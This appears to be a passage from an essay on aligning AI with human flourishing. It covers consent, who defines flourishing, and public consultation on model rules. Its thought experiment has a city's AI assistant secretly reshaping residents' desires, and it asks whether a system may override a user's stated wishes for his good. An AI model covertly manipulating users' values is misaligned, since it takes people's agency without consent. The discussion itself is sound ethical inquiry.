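*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) makes the related proposal that economics define a system's value as what it adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it. At critical thresholds, gains of one kind cannot make up for losses of another. If agency has such a threshold, no amount of satisfaction would excuse destroying it. The theory deliberately has no formula yet, because people must first decide whose flourishing counts, in which respects, and by what legitimate procedure.

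Both proposals would stop the city's programme, which leaves residents less able to change jobs or think about their lives. Both would normally allow piano lessons and therapy, which give people new abilities. Their implications are less clear for a benevolent version, in which the city secretly makes residents love friendship and study and then supplies plenty of both. This might well increase residents' capabilities, but Laukkonen and colleagues would object because the residents did not consent. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them act on their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets the goals. The requirement of consent rules out the benevolent version, and a designer who dropped it could accept that version in the name of flourishing.

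Requiring consent also means accepting some refusals. Laukkonen and colleagues allow that some people will want a system that just follows instructions. If a lonely man has chosen such a system, it can't keep urging him to see his friends, even if that would do him good. They worry about the alternative, a model with hidden values that pushes users towards one way of living while its makers call this benevolence. They don't settle when, if ever, a system may resist a person's stated wishes for the sake of his long-term good.

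They are just as unsure who has the standing to define flourishing, and mention individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Some cultures reject individual agency and free thought, so even a target that protects these will seem wrong to many people. Gabriel had suggested looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, instead of seeking the one true morality.

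There have been small attempts to consult the public. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how the Collective Intelligence Project, working with Anthropic, had 1,000 demographically representative people draft principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than a thousand people around the world and changed some of its rules for its models where the public disagreed with them, but rejected some proposals as too risky. Such consultation gives people a say, though the company still makes the final decision.

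Laukkonen and colleagues prefer many centres of control to one, with communities adapting AI systems to their own values. This would help in a case like the city's, because people elsewhere would have different assistants and might notice what had happened to its residents. Outsiders could also provide a rough reference path for measuring the assistant's influence. But community control protects only people who can leave. The elders of a closed sect could adapt an assistant to keep their children devout, and say that devotion is what they mean by flourishing.
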